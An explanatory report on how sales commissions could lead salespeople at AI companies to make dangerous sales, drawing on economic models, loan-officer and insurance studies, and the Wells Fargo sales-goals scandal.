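# Sales commissions as a safety risk in selling powerful AI systems

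## How salespeople are paid, and how pay can make a sale dangerous

A sales commission is pay that rises with what a salesperson sells. Banks, drug companies and software makers have long used commissions, and companies that build powerful AI systems now use them too, as they hire large sales forces to sell to businesses and governments. Commissions raise a safety question in AI that they don't raise in most trades, because some buyers could do serious harm with a capable system or be seriously harmed by it, and the person best placed to notice is often a salesperson who earns more if the deal goes through. Economists have studied this conflict of interest for decades, mostly in markets where the worst outcome is that a customer loses money.

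### The parts of a pay plan

A salesperson who sells to other companies usually earns a base salary, which doesn't depend on her sales, and a commission, which is a percentage of the value of the deals she closes. Her employer also sets a quota, the amount it expects her to sell in a quarter or a year. Her on-target earnings are her salary plus the commission she would earn by meeting that quota exactly. She can earn more or less than this, according to *On-target earnings (OTE)*, a glossary entry from the payroll software company Paylocity.

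*AE Models, Motions & Metrics* (Bertuzzi, 2026) surveyed 158 companies that sell to other businesses and found median on-target earnings of $200,000 against a median quota of $960,000. Missing quota is normal, since only 48% of sellers were at theirs.

Many plans add an accelerator, a higher commission rate on sales above quota. The simplest kind, set out in the pay consultancy Radford's *Accelerating Sales without Breaking the Bank* (2015), pays 5% on sales up to quota and 10% on sales beyond it. Other plans raise the rate in several steps. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) describes a Chinese clothing retailer whose shop teams earn 1.5 times the base rate once they reach the monthly target, 1.8 times at 30% above it and double at 60% above it. Rates at software companies can rise much more steeply. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (Managerial Econ, 2013), a blog summary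 of research by the economist Ian Larkin, gives a typical schedule that runs from 2% for a seller with $100,000 of sales to 25% for one with $8 million.

An accelerator makes a seller's commission on a deal depend on when it closes. The same contract can pay a seller twice as much in December as in March, though nothing about the customer has changed. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found that sellers cut prices to close deals in the quarter that paid them best.

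### What makes an AI sale dangerous

In this report, a dangerous sale is one that exposes the buyer or third parties to serious harm and that a careful seller would have refused or limited. It partly overlaps with mis-selling, an older term for selling a product that does not suit the buyer or selling it on misleading claims. The victim of mis-selling is normally the customer, who may find out and complain. But a criminal who buys an AI model to break into other people's computers gets what he wanted, and the people he harms have never met the salesperson.

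The clearest case is a sale to an unfit buyer. The buyer might be a front company for a customer the law bars from buying the system, or an honest organisation with nobody competent to supervise it.

A respectable buyer can also plan an unsuitable use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone and sets extra requirements for uses with a raised risk of harm to individuals, but it does not rule out any industry. Whether a sale is suitable therefore depends largely on what the buyer plans to do, which may first come up in a sales meeting. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, for example, requires human oversight and disclosure of AI involvement for legal, financial and employment uses, but only where consumers see the model's output. A seller who never asks who will read the output can treat a consumer service as an internal tool and overlook these requirements.

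A seller may also waive a safeguard to win a deal. Cloud providers loosen protections for some customers, often for good reasons. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* explains that a customer with highly confidential data may not want Microsoft to store its prompts or let staff read them. According to Microsoft's *Limited access*, only customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme can apply for modified monitoring or modified content filters, and they must meet further requirements. This arrangement is sensible as long as the provider can refuse, but it becomes dangerous when sellers offer the waiver in order to close a sale.

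Large buyers can bargain hard. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. According to the same record, Anthropic can negotiate exceptions, tailoring its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In the Pentagon dispute, the buyer applied the pressure and the company itself decided how to respond. When a salesperson on commission gets a smaller request of the same kind, part of her income depends on the answer.

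The last type is a false claim about reliability. A seller might tell a hospital that a model does not invent facts, or tell a bank that the model's work needs no human check. The product, the buyer and the use could all be acceptable with proper supervision, but the claim leads the buyer to go without it.

### One doubtful deal

A hypothetical seller of AI software has a quota of $2 million for the year and on-target earnings of $300,000, half salary and half commission. Her $150,000 commission is 7.5% of $2 million in sales, and the rate doubles to 15% above quota. Late in the year, she has sold $1.9 million when a new customer offers to sign for $400,000. The customer is vague about who will use the system and wants the monitoring turned off.

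The first $100,000 of the deal brings her up to quota and pays her $7,500. The other $300,000 is above quota and pays her $45,000. She earns $52,500 from the deal, about a third of her annual salary. Without the accelerator she would have earned $30,000.

The firm's margin on the deal, before it pays her commission, is $240,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the customer causes $50 million of harm. The expected cost is then $500,000, more than twice the margin. Anyone who had to bear the whole cost should refuse the deal unless the chance of that harm were below about 0.5%.

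The seller does not bear the cost of the harm, and perhaps the firm doesn't either. If the chance of harm is 1% and courts and regulators could make the firm pay at most $10 million, the firm's expected cost is at most $100,000, and the deal looks profitable to the firm as well. Putting the seller on a straight salary would then change little, because her employer would still want the contract signed. Commission adds a danger of its own mainly where the firm would turn the customer away if it knew what the seller knows.

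The pay figures are fairly realistic. If half of the median on-target earnings in Bertuzzi's survey were commission, the commission rate would be a little over 10%, higher than this seller's 7.5%. The harm figures are only assumptions, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the expected cost would be only $50,000 and the deal would be worth doing.

### Paying for one task when the job has two

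Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard starting point for understanding why a firm that does bear the cost would still pay its sellers this way, or stop doing so. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output. In their leading example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may drill what the test covers and neglect what it doesn't, such as curiosity and clear writing.

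The same reasoning fits a seller who has to screen her buyers. Write t₁ for the effort she puts into selling and t₂ for the effort she puts into screening. The firm can measure sales, with some noise, but it has no reliable measure of screening. Her pay can therefore depend only on sales:

pay = β + α × (t₁ + noise)

Here β is the salary and α is the strength of the commission. The salesperson puts t₁ hours into selling and t₂ into screening. The burden of this effort is C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. She earns α for each extra hour of selling and nothing for extra screening, so for any α above zero she puts all her effort into selling and t₂ falls to zero.

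If the commission α is zero, the firm can still ask for some screening and get it. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people on a salary will do a fair amount of work without further reward, and that up to this limit they do not mind how they divide it. If sales without screening are worth nothing to the firm, the best commission is exactly zero. That holds even for a seller who does not mind an uncertain income, so the result does not depend on the usual objection that commission makes employees bear risk.

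The condition about worthless sales is a strong one. On the numbers above, unscreened deals would be worth nothing on average only if about half of them were as bad as the $400,000 one. Most customers for AI software are presumably after help with paperwork. But the paper also has a milder version, in which selling and screening compete for the seller's energy without being perfect substitutes. The best commission is then

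B₁ − k × B₂

scaled down somewhat to allow for noise and the seller's dislike of risk. B₁ is the value to the firm of a little more selling, B₂ is the value of a little more screening, and k is the amount of screening lost for each extra unit of selling. Suppose an extra hour of selling earns the firm $2,000 and displaces half an hour of screening. Some commission is then worth paying as long as an hour of screening prevents less than $4,000 of expected harm. Beyond that point the formula turns negative, and since a seller can always sell less at no cost to herself, the practical answer is zero.

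Under this theory, commission can be justified, but the right rate depends on what a bad customer can do. If the worst case is a refund, B₂ is small and paying commission still makes sense. B₂ could be very large when the worst case is a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to estimate it.

There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies by Anderson and Schmittlein, in which firms tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. Firms also tended to do this where the job involved work other than selling, such as promoting new products. These studies cover who employs the seller and don't examine harm to customers or outsiders.

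The paper's remedy is to divide the job. An employer with two workers should give one the tasks it can measure and the other the tasks it cannot, and reserve strong incentives for the first. In an AI company, that would mean a sales gate, a check that a deal must pass before the company supplies the product, run by someone with the power to refuse and no stake in the sale. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some jobs cannot be divided, and selling may be partly one of them, because the seller has been in the meetings and a reviewer who has only her notes will see only what she chose to write down.

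### One person who finds customers and judges them

In the model so far, the seller fails to screen because her effort goes elsewhere. The woman with the $400,000 deal has a different problem. She has already noticed, without effort, that something is wrong, and the commission affects what she does about her doubt.

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models an agent who has to find customers and also advise them on whether the product suits them. Only she sees the evidence about suitability. In a simplified version in the appendix, the agent searches for a customer at a cost c to herself and finds one with probability m. The product suits a fraction q of customers, and she can tell which. She earns a salary w, plus a commission b if she makes a sale. If she sells to an unsuitable customer, the firm finds out with probability p, and she then gets neither salary nor commission.

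The firm wants her to search and to sell only to suitable customers. For the search to be worth her while, the commission must satisfy

m × q × b ≥ c

and for her to turn an unsuitable customer away, her certain salary must be worth at least as much as the gamble on not being found out:

w ≥ (1 − p) × (w + b), or equivalently w ≥ b × (1 − p) / p

The two requirements conflict. The harder it is to find good customers, the larger the commission the firm has to pay, and a larger commission requires a larger salary to offset the temptation to sell to bad ones. When an agent brings in no sale, the firm cannot tell whether she was idle or found a customer and honestly turned him away, so it has to pay her a salary that she would also collect for doing nothing.

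With $52,500 in the second condition, the seller needs to have $52,500 of salary at stake if the firm uncovers half of all bad sales. She needs $472,500 if it uncovers one in ten, and about $5.2 million if it learns of a bad sale only when the disaster happens, at a 1% chance. Her actual salary is $150,000, which would restrain her only if the firm caught at least 26% of bad sales and took back the whole year's pay each time. The model leaves out careers and consciences, which are probably what restrain many real salespeople. Still, the calculation suggests that an ordinary salary does little to prevent a rare harm that surfaces late.

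In the full model, the agent sees only an imperfect sign of whether the product suits the customer, and the firm uses the pay plan to set how strong that sign must be before she recommends a purchase. Inderst and Ottaviani call this threshold the suitability standard. They find that the firm sets it so low that the weakest sales lose money once expected penalties are counted. An owner who did her own selling would refuse those customers, but the firm accepts them because a stricter standard would require it to pay its agents more.

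The standard rises with the penalty the firm expects for a bad sale and with the chance of detecting one. It falls as customers become harder to find. New competitors can therefore lower it by making each sale harder to get, although price cuts in response push it up by making each sale less tempting. Industry self-regulation helps, but a firm that sells through agents would choose a milder penalty than is best for society, even if it could penalize itself as heavily as a government could. This is because the firm counts the extra pay to agents as a cost, while for society that pay is only a transfer. Giving the two tasks to different people raises the standard, which agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom, though the argument is different.

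Inderst and Ottaviani had pensions, mortgages and insurance in mind, and two of the forces that discipline the firm in their model look weaker in the AI case. Customers in the model expect some mis-selling and pay less because of it, so the firm gains from a reputation for honest advice, but a buyer with bad intentions would pay more for a seller who asks no questions. Disgruntled customers can also expose mis-selling in the model, but a buyer with bad intentions will not complain. If he has also had the monitoring switched off, the probability of detection, p, falls further, so waiving that safeguard makes the sale both more dangerous and harder to discover. The model fits false claims about reliability much better, because the customer is then a victim with good reason to complain.

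Much also depends on the salary. *Misselling (financial) products*, a companion analysis, looks at firms that can pay only commission. These firms can enforce standards of advice only up to a certain level, and within that range a higher standard goes with a higher commission. A low commission rate is therefore not by itself a sign of careful selling.

### The case for commission, and when the danger should be small

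Firms have good reasons to pay commission. Selling is hard to supervise, many approaches to customers fail, and a closed deal is at least some evidence that the salesperson did the work. Few sales directors would rely on a large team to keep up its effort if pay didn't depend on results. Inderst and Ottaviani's model goes further and assumes that an agent without commission doesn't look for customers at all. That is too pessimistic about salaried people, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people do some work without commission.

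Commission should also attract able sellers, who gain the most from it, and managers at the Chinese retailer told Kuhn and Yu that they paid higher rates partly to keep high performers. But Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* describes research showing that a higher rate also makes the job more attractive to weak sellers, and can sometimes leave a firm with a worse pool of applicants.

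Commission also lowers a firm's fixed costs. A hundred sellers on the invented plan cost $15 million a year in salaries, and the other $15 million is owed only if they bring in $200 million of sales. A firm that paid the full $300,000 as salary would owe all $30 million even in a bad year. About half of sellers miss quota, so this difference matters, most of all to a young company. Restricting commission is not necessarily an improvement, however. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) studied advisers whom several suppliers compete to pay, and found that caps and compulsory disclosure can have unintended effects.

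The models suggest that commission should do little harm where customers, even bad ones, cannot do much damage with the product. This is the clearest case. Danger should also be low where customers come on their own, since the firm then has less need of steep commissions to find them, and where bad sales are discovered quickly and the firm itself has to pay for them. A flat rate helps a little, because no deal suddenly doubles in value at the end of the year, and a firm can go further by holding back part of the commission until it sees how the customer behaves. For the most capable AI systems, the most important condition is probably the sales gate, where someone outside the commission plan decides whether to sell and has information about the buyer that did not come from the seller.

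That condition can easily be met on paper without being met in practice. The seller's manager is the natural person to approve an exception, but managers often have quotas too. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior* (Benson, 2013) used pay records from 244 firms and attributed 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers to managers' interest in meeting their own targets. If the doubtful $400,000 would also bring the manager up to her quota, her signature on the waiver is a weak check.

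## Field experiments and pay records: what commission changes

If customers fare badly at a firm that pays high commissions, the commissions aren't necessarily to blame, because the firm may also hire pushier people or sell a worse product than its rivals. Isolating the effect of pay requires changing it for some sellers and not others, which employers rarely let researchers do. Most of the good evidence comes from banks, where loan officers decide whom to lend to and researchers can later check from the records who repaid.

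A loan resembles a sale to an unfit AI customer in that the borrower wants the deal, knows more about his own prospects than the loan officer does, and has no reason to complain if she overlooks something.

### Paying for approvals

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran the cleanest test. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, typically with ten years' experience, to judge real applications for small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad and could pay the officers on the spot according to how good their decisions were. Each session had six files: four loans that the borrower repaid, one that defaulted and one application that the lender had turned down. The officers did not know this mix. The researchers randomly assigned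 a pay scheme to each session and collected 14,675 decisions.

| Pay scheme | Rupees for approving a good loan | Rupees for approving a bad loan | Rupees for turning a loan down | Files approved | Defaulting loans turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak quality pay | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 28% |
| Strong quality pay | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 39% |
| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 19% |

An officer who cared only about money would use a different cut-off under each scheme. If p is the chance that a loan is good, she should approve it under weak quality pay when 20p is more than 10, which means p is above one half. Under strong quality pay, she should approve it when 50p is more than 100(1 − p), which means p is above two thirds. Under volume pay, she should approve every loan without reading the file.

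The officers on volume pay turned down 16% of files even though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues think concern for their careers and reputations held them back. Volume pay still raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points compared with weak quality pay. The increase was about as large for loans that went bad as for good loans, though the estimate for bad loans is less certain because there were fewer of them.

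Officers on volume pay opened about as many sections of each file as officers on weak quality pay, so volume pay did not clearly make them read less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a seller on commission will stop screening, but these officers mostly kept reading and acted less on what they read. The seller with the doubtful $400,000 deal is in a position more like theirs than like the one the theory describes.

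The one exception came in sessions where officers had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section of the file. In those sessions, officers from private banks, about a quarter of the sample, cut their spending sharply when they moved to volume pay, while officers from public-sector banks did not. Cole and colleagues tested many differences of this kind, so this one could be due to chance, but private bankers are probably the better guide to how software salespeople would behave.

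Strong quality pay led officers to screen more. They spent an average of 3.19 rupees per file on information, compared with 2.01 under weak quality pay, and the lender's profit per approved loan was about $150 to $175 higher. But differences between officers mattered more than the pay scheme. Under weak quality pay, an officer at the 75th percentile for diligence read 45% more sections than one at the 25th, whereas moving to strong quality pay raised reading by 23%.

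The effect of volume pay on profit is less clear. It was close to zero in the main analysis and clearly negative, at −$166 per approved loan, only in the sessions where information cost money. The loans carried interest of 15% to 30%, and lending made money on average under every scheme. Officers on volume pay made the right decision slightly more often, in 65% of cases against 64% under the other two schemes, because most applicants were good and the additional good loans they approved outnumbered the additional bad ones. An employer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Tracking only accuracy does little harm when a bad customer costs a few thousand dollars, but it would be a poor way to judge sales of a product that one customer could use to do catastrophic damage.

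The experiment's main weakness is that it was an exercise. The officers judged past loans, so nobody could lose money or a job over a decision. They also never met the applicants or had to find them, which removes the conflict between finding customers and judging them that Inderst and Ottaviani consider central.

### A bank that switched from salary to volume pay

One of the largest commercial banks in the United States created that conflict because competitors were paying their loan officers for volume and its managers wanted to try the same. In *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) analysed the bank's New England records for 2004 and 2005, covering more than 30,000 applications and over 130 officers. In 2004 all the officers earned a fixed salary. In January 2005 the bank moved about half of them to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus, and expected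 them to find new business. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided.

A merger had left the bank with two computer systems for personnel, and it introduced the bonus for the officers on the system where this was easier, rather than for officers chosen at random. Agarwal and Ben-David checked that the two groups had similar applicants and made similar decisions in 2004, and then compared how each group's lending changed in 2005.

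Loan officers on the bonus made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They attracted no more applications than before, so the growth came from approving a larger share of applicants. They approved more money than the customer had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with about 3% for officers on salary. The share of loans that fell seriously behind within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 4.3%.

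The rise in the overall default rate understates how risky the extra loans were. Suppose the bank would have made 100 loans on the old terms, of which 4.3 default. With the bonus it makes 131 loans, and 5.5% of them, or 7.2, default. If the original 100 still default at the old rate, 2.9 of the 31 extra loans default, which is about 9%, more than twice the old rate. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the officers also increased the size of the loans they would have made anyway, and larger loans were riskier.

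On paper, the approved loans looked as safe as before. Officers on the bonus gave nearly twice as much weight to outside credit scores, while their own risk ratings, which drew partly on customer interviews, no longer had a detectable influence on approval. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers disregarded unfavourable things they had learned in person. Nobody recorded what the officers had learned, so they infer this from the defaults, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for why loans that looked equally safe performed worse.

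The bank had controls in place when this happened. The branch manager and the loan officer made each credit decision together, and the manager's own pay and prospects depended on how those decisions turned out. Officers could also lose the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. These are roughly the controls one would recommend to an AI company, and they did not prevent the decline. My guess is that they failed because the manager and the reviewers mostly saw the file the officer had put together.

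The bank noticed the defaults. Its risk managers followed the trial month by month, and at the start of 2006 they advised ending it. The bank then put everyone back on salary.

The evidence is strong, but it comes from one bank in one year. Everyone on the bonus was on the same computer system, so anything else that changed in those branches in 2005 would look like an effect of pay, although managers told Agarwal and Ben-David that nothing else had changed. The bank also introduced the bonus, the duty to find customers and the reward for speed at the same time, so their effects can't be separated using the records. The estimated increase in lending also changed, from 19% in an early draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2012), to 31% later. The estimated rise in defaults has been steadier, at 24% to 28% of the base rate in every version.

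An employer might respond by replacing the officer's judgement with a score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examined score-based lending by officers whose pay depended on volume. The officers scored the same application repeatedly until it cleared the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. An automatic check on AI customers would have the same flaw if the salesperson filled in the form and could resubmit it.

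### Paying later

Deferral means paying part of a reward later, so that the employer can withhold it if the sale turns out badly. Cole and colleagues tested the delay by making some officers wait 90 days for their money. In the sessions where information cost money, strong quality pay raised spending on it by 0.8 to 1.2 rupees per file when officers were paid immediately, but the increase disappeared when they had to wait.

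Delaying payment may also have weakened the effects of volume pay. The loss of profit per approved loan shrank from $166 to $55, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. The effect on approvals was small and depended on the method of analysis.

The officers on deferred volume pay were certain to get their money after 90 days, whatever happened to the loans. Employers who defer commission normally want the power to withhold it, and the experiment did not test that for volume pay. The researchers could pay for quality immediately, but a real employer has to wait to find out which customers were good, so its practical choice is between volume pay now and quality pay later. Cole and colleagues estimate that officers waiting for strong quality pay had approval rates 11 to 13 percentage points lower than officers who got volume pay immediately. With the delay, the employer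 lost the extra diligence, but the officers no longer had a reason to approve everything.

Three months is a short wait when a customer's misuse of an AI system might take years to surface. A salesperson may expect to have changed jobs by then, and so would value the deferred money less.

A clawback, which makes employees return pay they have already received, has done no better in experiments so far. Cole and colleagues gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers bought slightly more information, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and profits hardly changed. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a much larger trial, covering 294 car dealerships. Some received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. Their sales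 fell by 5%, which Pierce attributes partly to stronger incentives for gaming the scheme. But these dealers lost money for selling too little, and a clawback for selling to the wrong customer might work quite differently.

### Advice to buyers who know less than the seller

In insurance, a bad sale usually hurts the customer. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar trained people to pose as buyers and sent them to life-insurance agents in two Indian cities. The buyers followed scripts, and the researchers did not tell them what the study was about.

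The choice was mainly between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole-life insurance, which adds a savings plan. Whole-life policies in India were very poor value. In one example, a 35-year-old man could buy a policy with savings for 25,186 rupees a year over 16 years, or term cover for 2,767 rupees a year over 25 years. If he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates, he would have more cover throughout and about 50% more money at the end.

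The agent, however, had a financial reason to sell the policy with savings. At one bank that sold insurance, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on policies with savings and 25% on term policies. At those rates, the agent in the example would earn about 8,800 rupees from the policy with savings and 700 from the term policy.

When the buyer needed term insurance and asked for affordable cover, 5% of agents recommended only a term policy and 74% recommended only whole life. Some agents said term insurance was not for women, or was only for government employees. One offered a whole-life policy and called it term.

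The agents also tended to agree with whatever the customer already believed. Anagol and colleagues randomly varied which product the buyer needed and which one the buyer had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when the buyer needed it, and 10 points more likely when the buyer had merely heard it was good. They went along with mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable policy would have paid them more, presumably because contradicting a customer puts the sale at risk. Someone selling AI systems may likewise go along with a customer who is already convinced that a model needs no human check.

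Competition helped a little. Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a term policy if a buyer who needed one had heard good things about whole life from a rival agent rather than a friend. But they usually recommended it alongside a whole-life policy, which makes little sense for someone who only wants cover.

The researchers randomized the customers but not the agents' pay, and they had no comparison group of salaried agents. The study therefore can't show how much of the bad advice a salary would have prevented. Some agents may have given bad advice because they didn't understand what they were selling.

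A change in the rules provides better evidence that commission influenced the agents. From 1 July 2010, the Indian regulator required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, whose value depends on investments in shares. Anagol and colleagues compared visits shortly before and after that date. Agents became much less likely to recommend the unit-linked policy and turned to whole-life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Something else could have changed at about the same time, but ignorance of the products would not explain why agents switched when they did.

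Disclosure has a mixed record elsewhere too. Anagol and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Cain and others in which advisers exploited the trust that disclosure created and gave worse advice. They also cite an insurance experiment by De Meza and others in which disclosure made no difference to buyers. But Bertrand and Morse found that people took out fewer payday loans once they saw how the fees added up over time. That information was about what the customer would pay, which is probably easier to use than information about what the seller will earn.

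### Discounts that pay the seller

Larkin studied price cuts at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the product in this research most similar to AI. Larkin estimates that the discounts salespeople gave to close deals in their best-paid quarters cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

A simple example shows how an accelerator could cause such a large loss. Suppose a seller who is already above quota earns 15% on a deal signed this year, but would earn 7.5% if the customer signed next year. On a $400,000 contract, that is $60,000 now or $30,000 later. She could cut the price almost in half and still earn more by closing now. A 10% discount would cost her employer $40,000 but reduce her commission by only $6,000.

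Nobody assigned these salespeople to different pay plans, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. Customers who sign at the end of a quarter may differ from those who sign earlier, and a vendor may have its own reasons to charge them less. Larkin checked the second possibility. Agarwal and Ben-David's 2014 draft on the bank trial offers some support from another trade, reporting that poor loans were more common among those made at the end of the month. These findings would not surprise people in the business. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, writes from experience at two enterprise software companies that a salesperson cares about the commission plan more than almost anything else, except perhaps which territory she gets.

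Larkin measured prices and did not look at harm to customers or outsiders. But the same incentive should apply to other concessions, perhaps more strongly. A discount slightly reduces the seller's commission, while switching off a customer's monitoring does not, so a seller who can offer either has more reason to switch off the monitoring to get a signature before the quarter ends.

### Buyers with their own experts

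Most companies that buy AI systems are better informed than a family buying life insurance. They can test a model before they sign and ask a rival vendor for a second opinion. Anagol and colleagues found that buyers who seemed less knowledgeable were more likely to hear the wrong recommendation, so the insurance results probably overstate how often a large bank or hospital would fall for a false claim about reliability. The results may be a fair guide to sales to small firms, or to large ones where the person who signs the contract doesn't understand the technology.

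Expertise protects much less in the other cases. In the bank studies, the applicant gained from a careless approval, at least at first, and the lender bore the loss. A more expert applicant would only have been better at making the file look good. The same goes for an AI customer who wants the system for a harmful purpose, so the finding that volume pay leads to more approvals of bad applicants should carry over fairly well to unfit corporate buyers. Expert buyers are also the most likely to know when a vendor's quarter ends and to hold out for concessions until then.

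The size of the effect may not carry over to AI sales. A third of the files in the Indian experiment were bad, and about one loan in twenty at the American bank went bad within a year, so the officers saw doubtful cases often and the bank could count its mistakes. Seriously dangerous AI customers are presumably far rarer, and a salesperson might go years without meeting one. If an AI company waited, as the bank did, for enough bad sales to show up in its figures, the harm it wanted to prevent would already have happened.

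## Wells Fargo: sales goals and the failure of the bank's controls

The bank in Agarwal and Ben-David's study saw its loans go bad and dropped the bonus after a year. Wells Fargo, another large American bank, kept its sales goals until October 2016, even though its investigators had noticed in 2002 that more staff were gaming their sales figures. One of the investigators recommended reducing or abolishing the goals in 2004. By the time the bank dropped them, it had fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct in just over five years.

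The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the independent directors on the bank's board. Their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The report's account of who misled whom calls for some caution, because the directors had sat on the board during some of these events and Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the branch business, refused an interview. The other main source is the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), in which the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), ruled against Tolstedt's risk officer after a 38-day hearing. The OCC had its own reputation to protect, because its examiners had supervised Wells Fargo throughout.

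### How the goals reached the branches

Wells Fargo's more than 6,000 branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank. Each year Tolstedt and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, decided how many products the division should sell, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. They usually wanted significant growth over the previous year. The division then split the total among regions, districts and branches. Insiders called the annual goals "50/50 plans" because the leadership expected only half the regions to meet their goals.

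The bank set each year's sales target by adding growth to the previous year's total, which included many accounts that customers never used. Managers called these accounts junk, and a branch that had sold them one year had to sell more of them the next to meet its target.

Bonuses for branch staff were small. In early 2012 a banker could receive $250 for a quarter in which they averaged about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for eleven a day, or $800 for thirteen. A quarter has about 60 working days, so the $800 bonus was about a dollar a sale. Staff could also earn bonuses for such things as profit and customer service, but their bonuses were still far smaller than the $52,500 that the AI seller in the earlier example would make on one doubtful contract.

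A banker's career depended heavily on sales. After 2010 the bank tied performance ratings to the sales goals, so bankers who missed them risked a bad review as well as a lost bonus. Managers regularly promoted the best sellers. Until 2014, daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked districts against one another. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes, formed a gauntlet and made each manager run down it to a whiteboard to report the number of sales. Each January, a campaign called Jump into January raised the daily targets. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the campaign would hurt sales for the whole year.

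Accounts differ on how often the bank fired people for missing sales goals. Witnesses told the directors that it sometimes did, but the directors could not establish how many people were fired for this reason. Two witnesses said that in about 2013 or 2014 the division's human resources staff told managers to stop the practice. The risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, testified to the OCC that between 2013 and 2016 a missed goal could contribute to a dismissal but could not be the only or main reason. Staff turnover was at least 30% a year from 2011 to 2015 and peaked at 41%. Some of this was normal for the industry. In 2010 the division lost 33% of its tellers, compared with 28% at other financial companies.

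### What staff did to meet them

Some employees opened accounts and issued cards without asking the customer. Others told customers that a product came only as part of a package, or signed them up for online banking without their consent. Staff also held back genuine applications until the next sales period, much as software sellers time their deals. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and four other relatives had 57 between them.

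The bank's attempts to measure quality led to further misconduct. At one time a banker got credit for a new account only if it had $100 in it, so some bankers transferred the money from the customer's other accounts or used their own. The bank called this simulated funding. It also phoned customers to ask about the service, and some staff replaced the phone numbers of customers who might complain. In one branch, a manager and her team erased at least 192 numbers. The loan officers did something similar when they resubmitted an application until its score cleared the cut-off.

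PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, later identified about 1.9 million potentially unauthorised accounts from January 2013 to September 2016. The true number could be lower, because PwC counted every account it could not rule out, or higher, because it left out debit cards and several kinds of misconduct. Most customers lost little or no money. Of the accounts that customers never funded, only 1.7% incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. In concluding that the practice harmed nobody, managers overlooked the misuse of customers' names and personal data and, according to the OCC, damage to customers' credit scores.

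### The controls inside the branch business

Nine groups were in a position to notice or stop this.

| Control | Whom it answered to | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sales integrity task forces | Mainly the branch business | Recommend changes |
| Ethics hotline | Passed sales complaints to the branch business's monitoring team | Pass on complaints |
| Branch business's risk officer | Tolstedt, with a weaker line to central risk | Monitor staff, challenge the goals |
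| Internal investigations | Audit; human resources from 2012; central risk from 2014 | Investigate individuals, recommend dismissal |
| Chief risk officer | Chief executive | Ask questions, alert the board, recommend pay cuts |
| Lawyers | General counsel | Advise |
| Human resources | Branch staff to Tolstedt, central staff to top management | Chair the committee with authority over pay plans |
| Audit | Board's audit committee | Test and rate the other controls |
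| Board | Shareholders | Change the goals, the pay and the leadership |

The bank set up its first task force in 2002, the year investigators found that almost an entire Colorado branch had been gaming a sales campaign. The task force saw that cases were rising and that sales incentives were partly responsible. It introduced ethics training and adjusted some bonus rules, and the division began to track how many new accounts customers funded. The task force left the sales goals unchanged and relied on teaching staff the rules and punishing those who broke them.

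A second task force had better information. In August 2004 a manager in internal investigations wrote that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and dismissals from 21 to 223. The manager explained that staff felt they could not meet their goals honestly and cheated because they feared losing their jobs. Two other banks had seen far fewer such dismissals after changing their incentives. The memo reached the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and human resources staff in the branch business, but the task force left these findings out when it wrote to Tolstedt that December. In 2012 another team told her deputies to stop raising the goals. The division lowered them slightly for 2013 and put more effort into training and monitoring.

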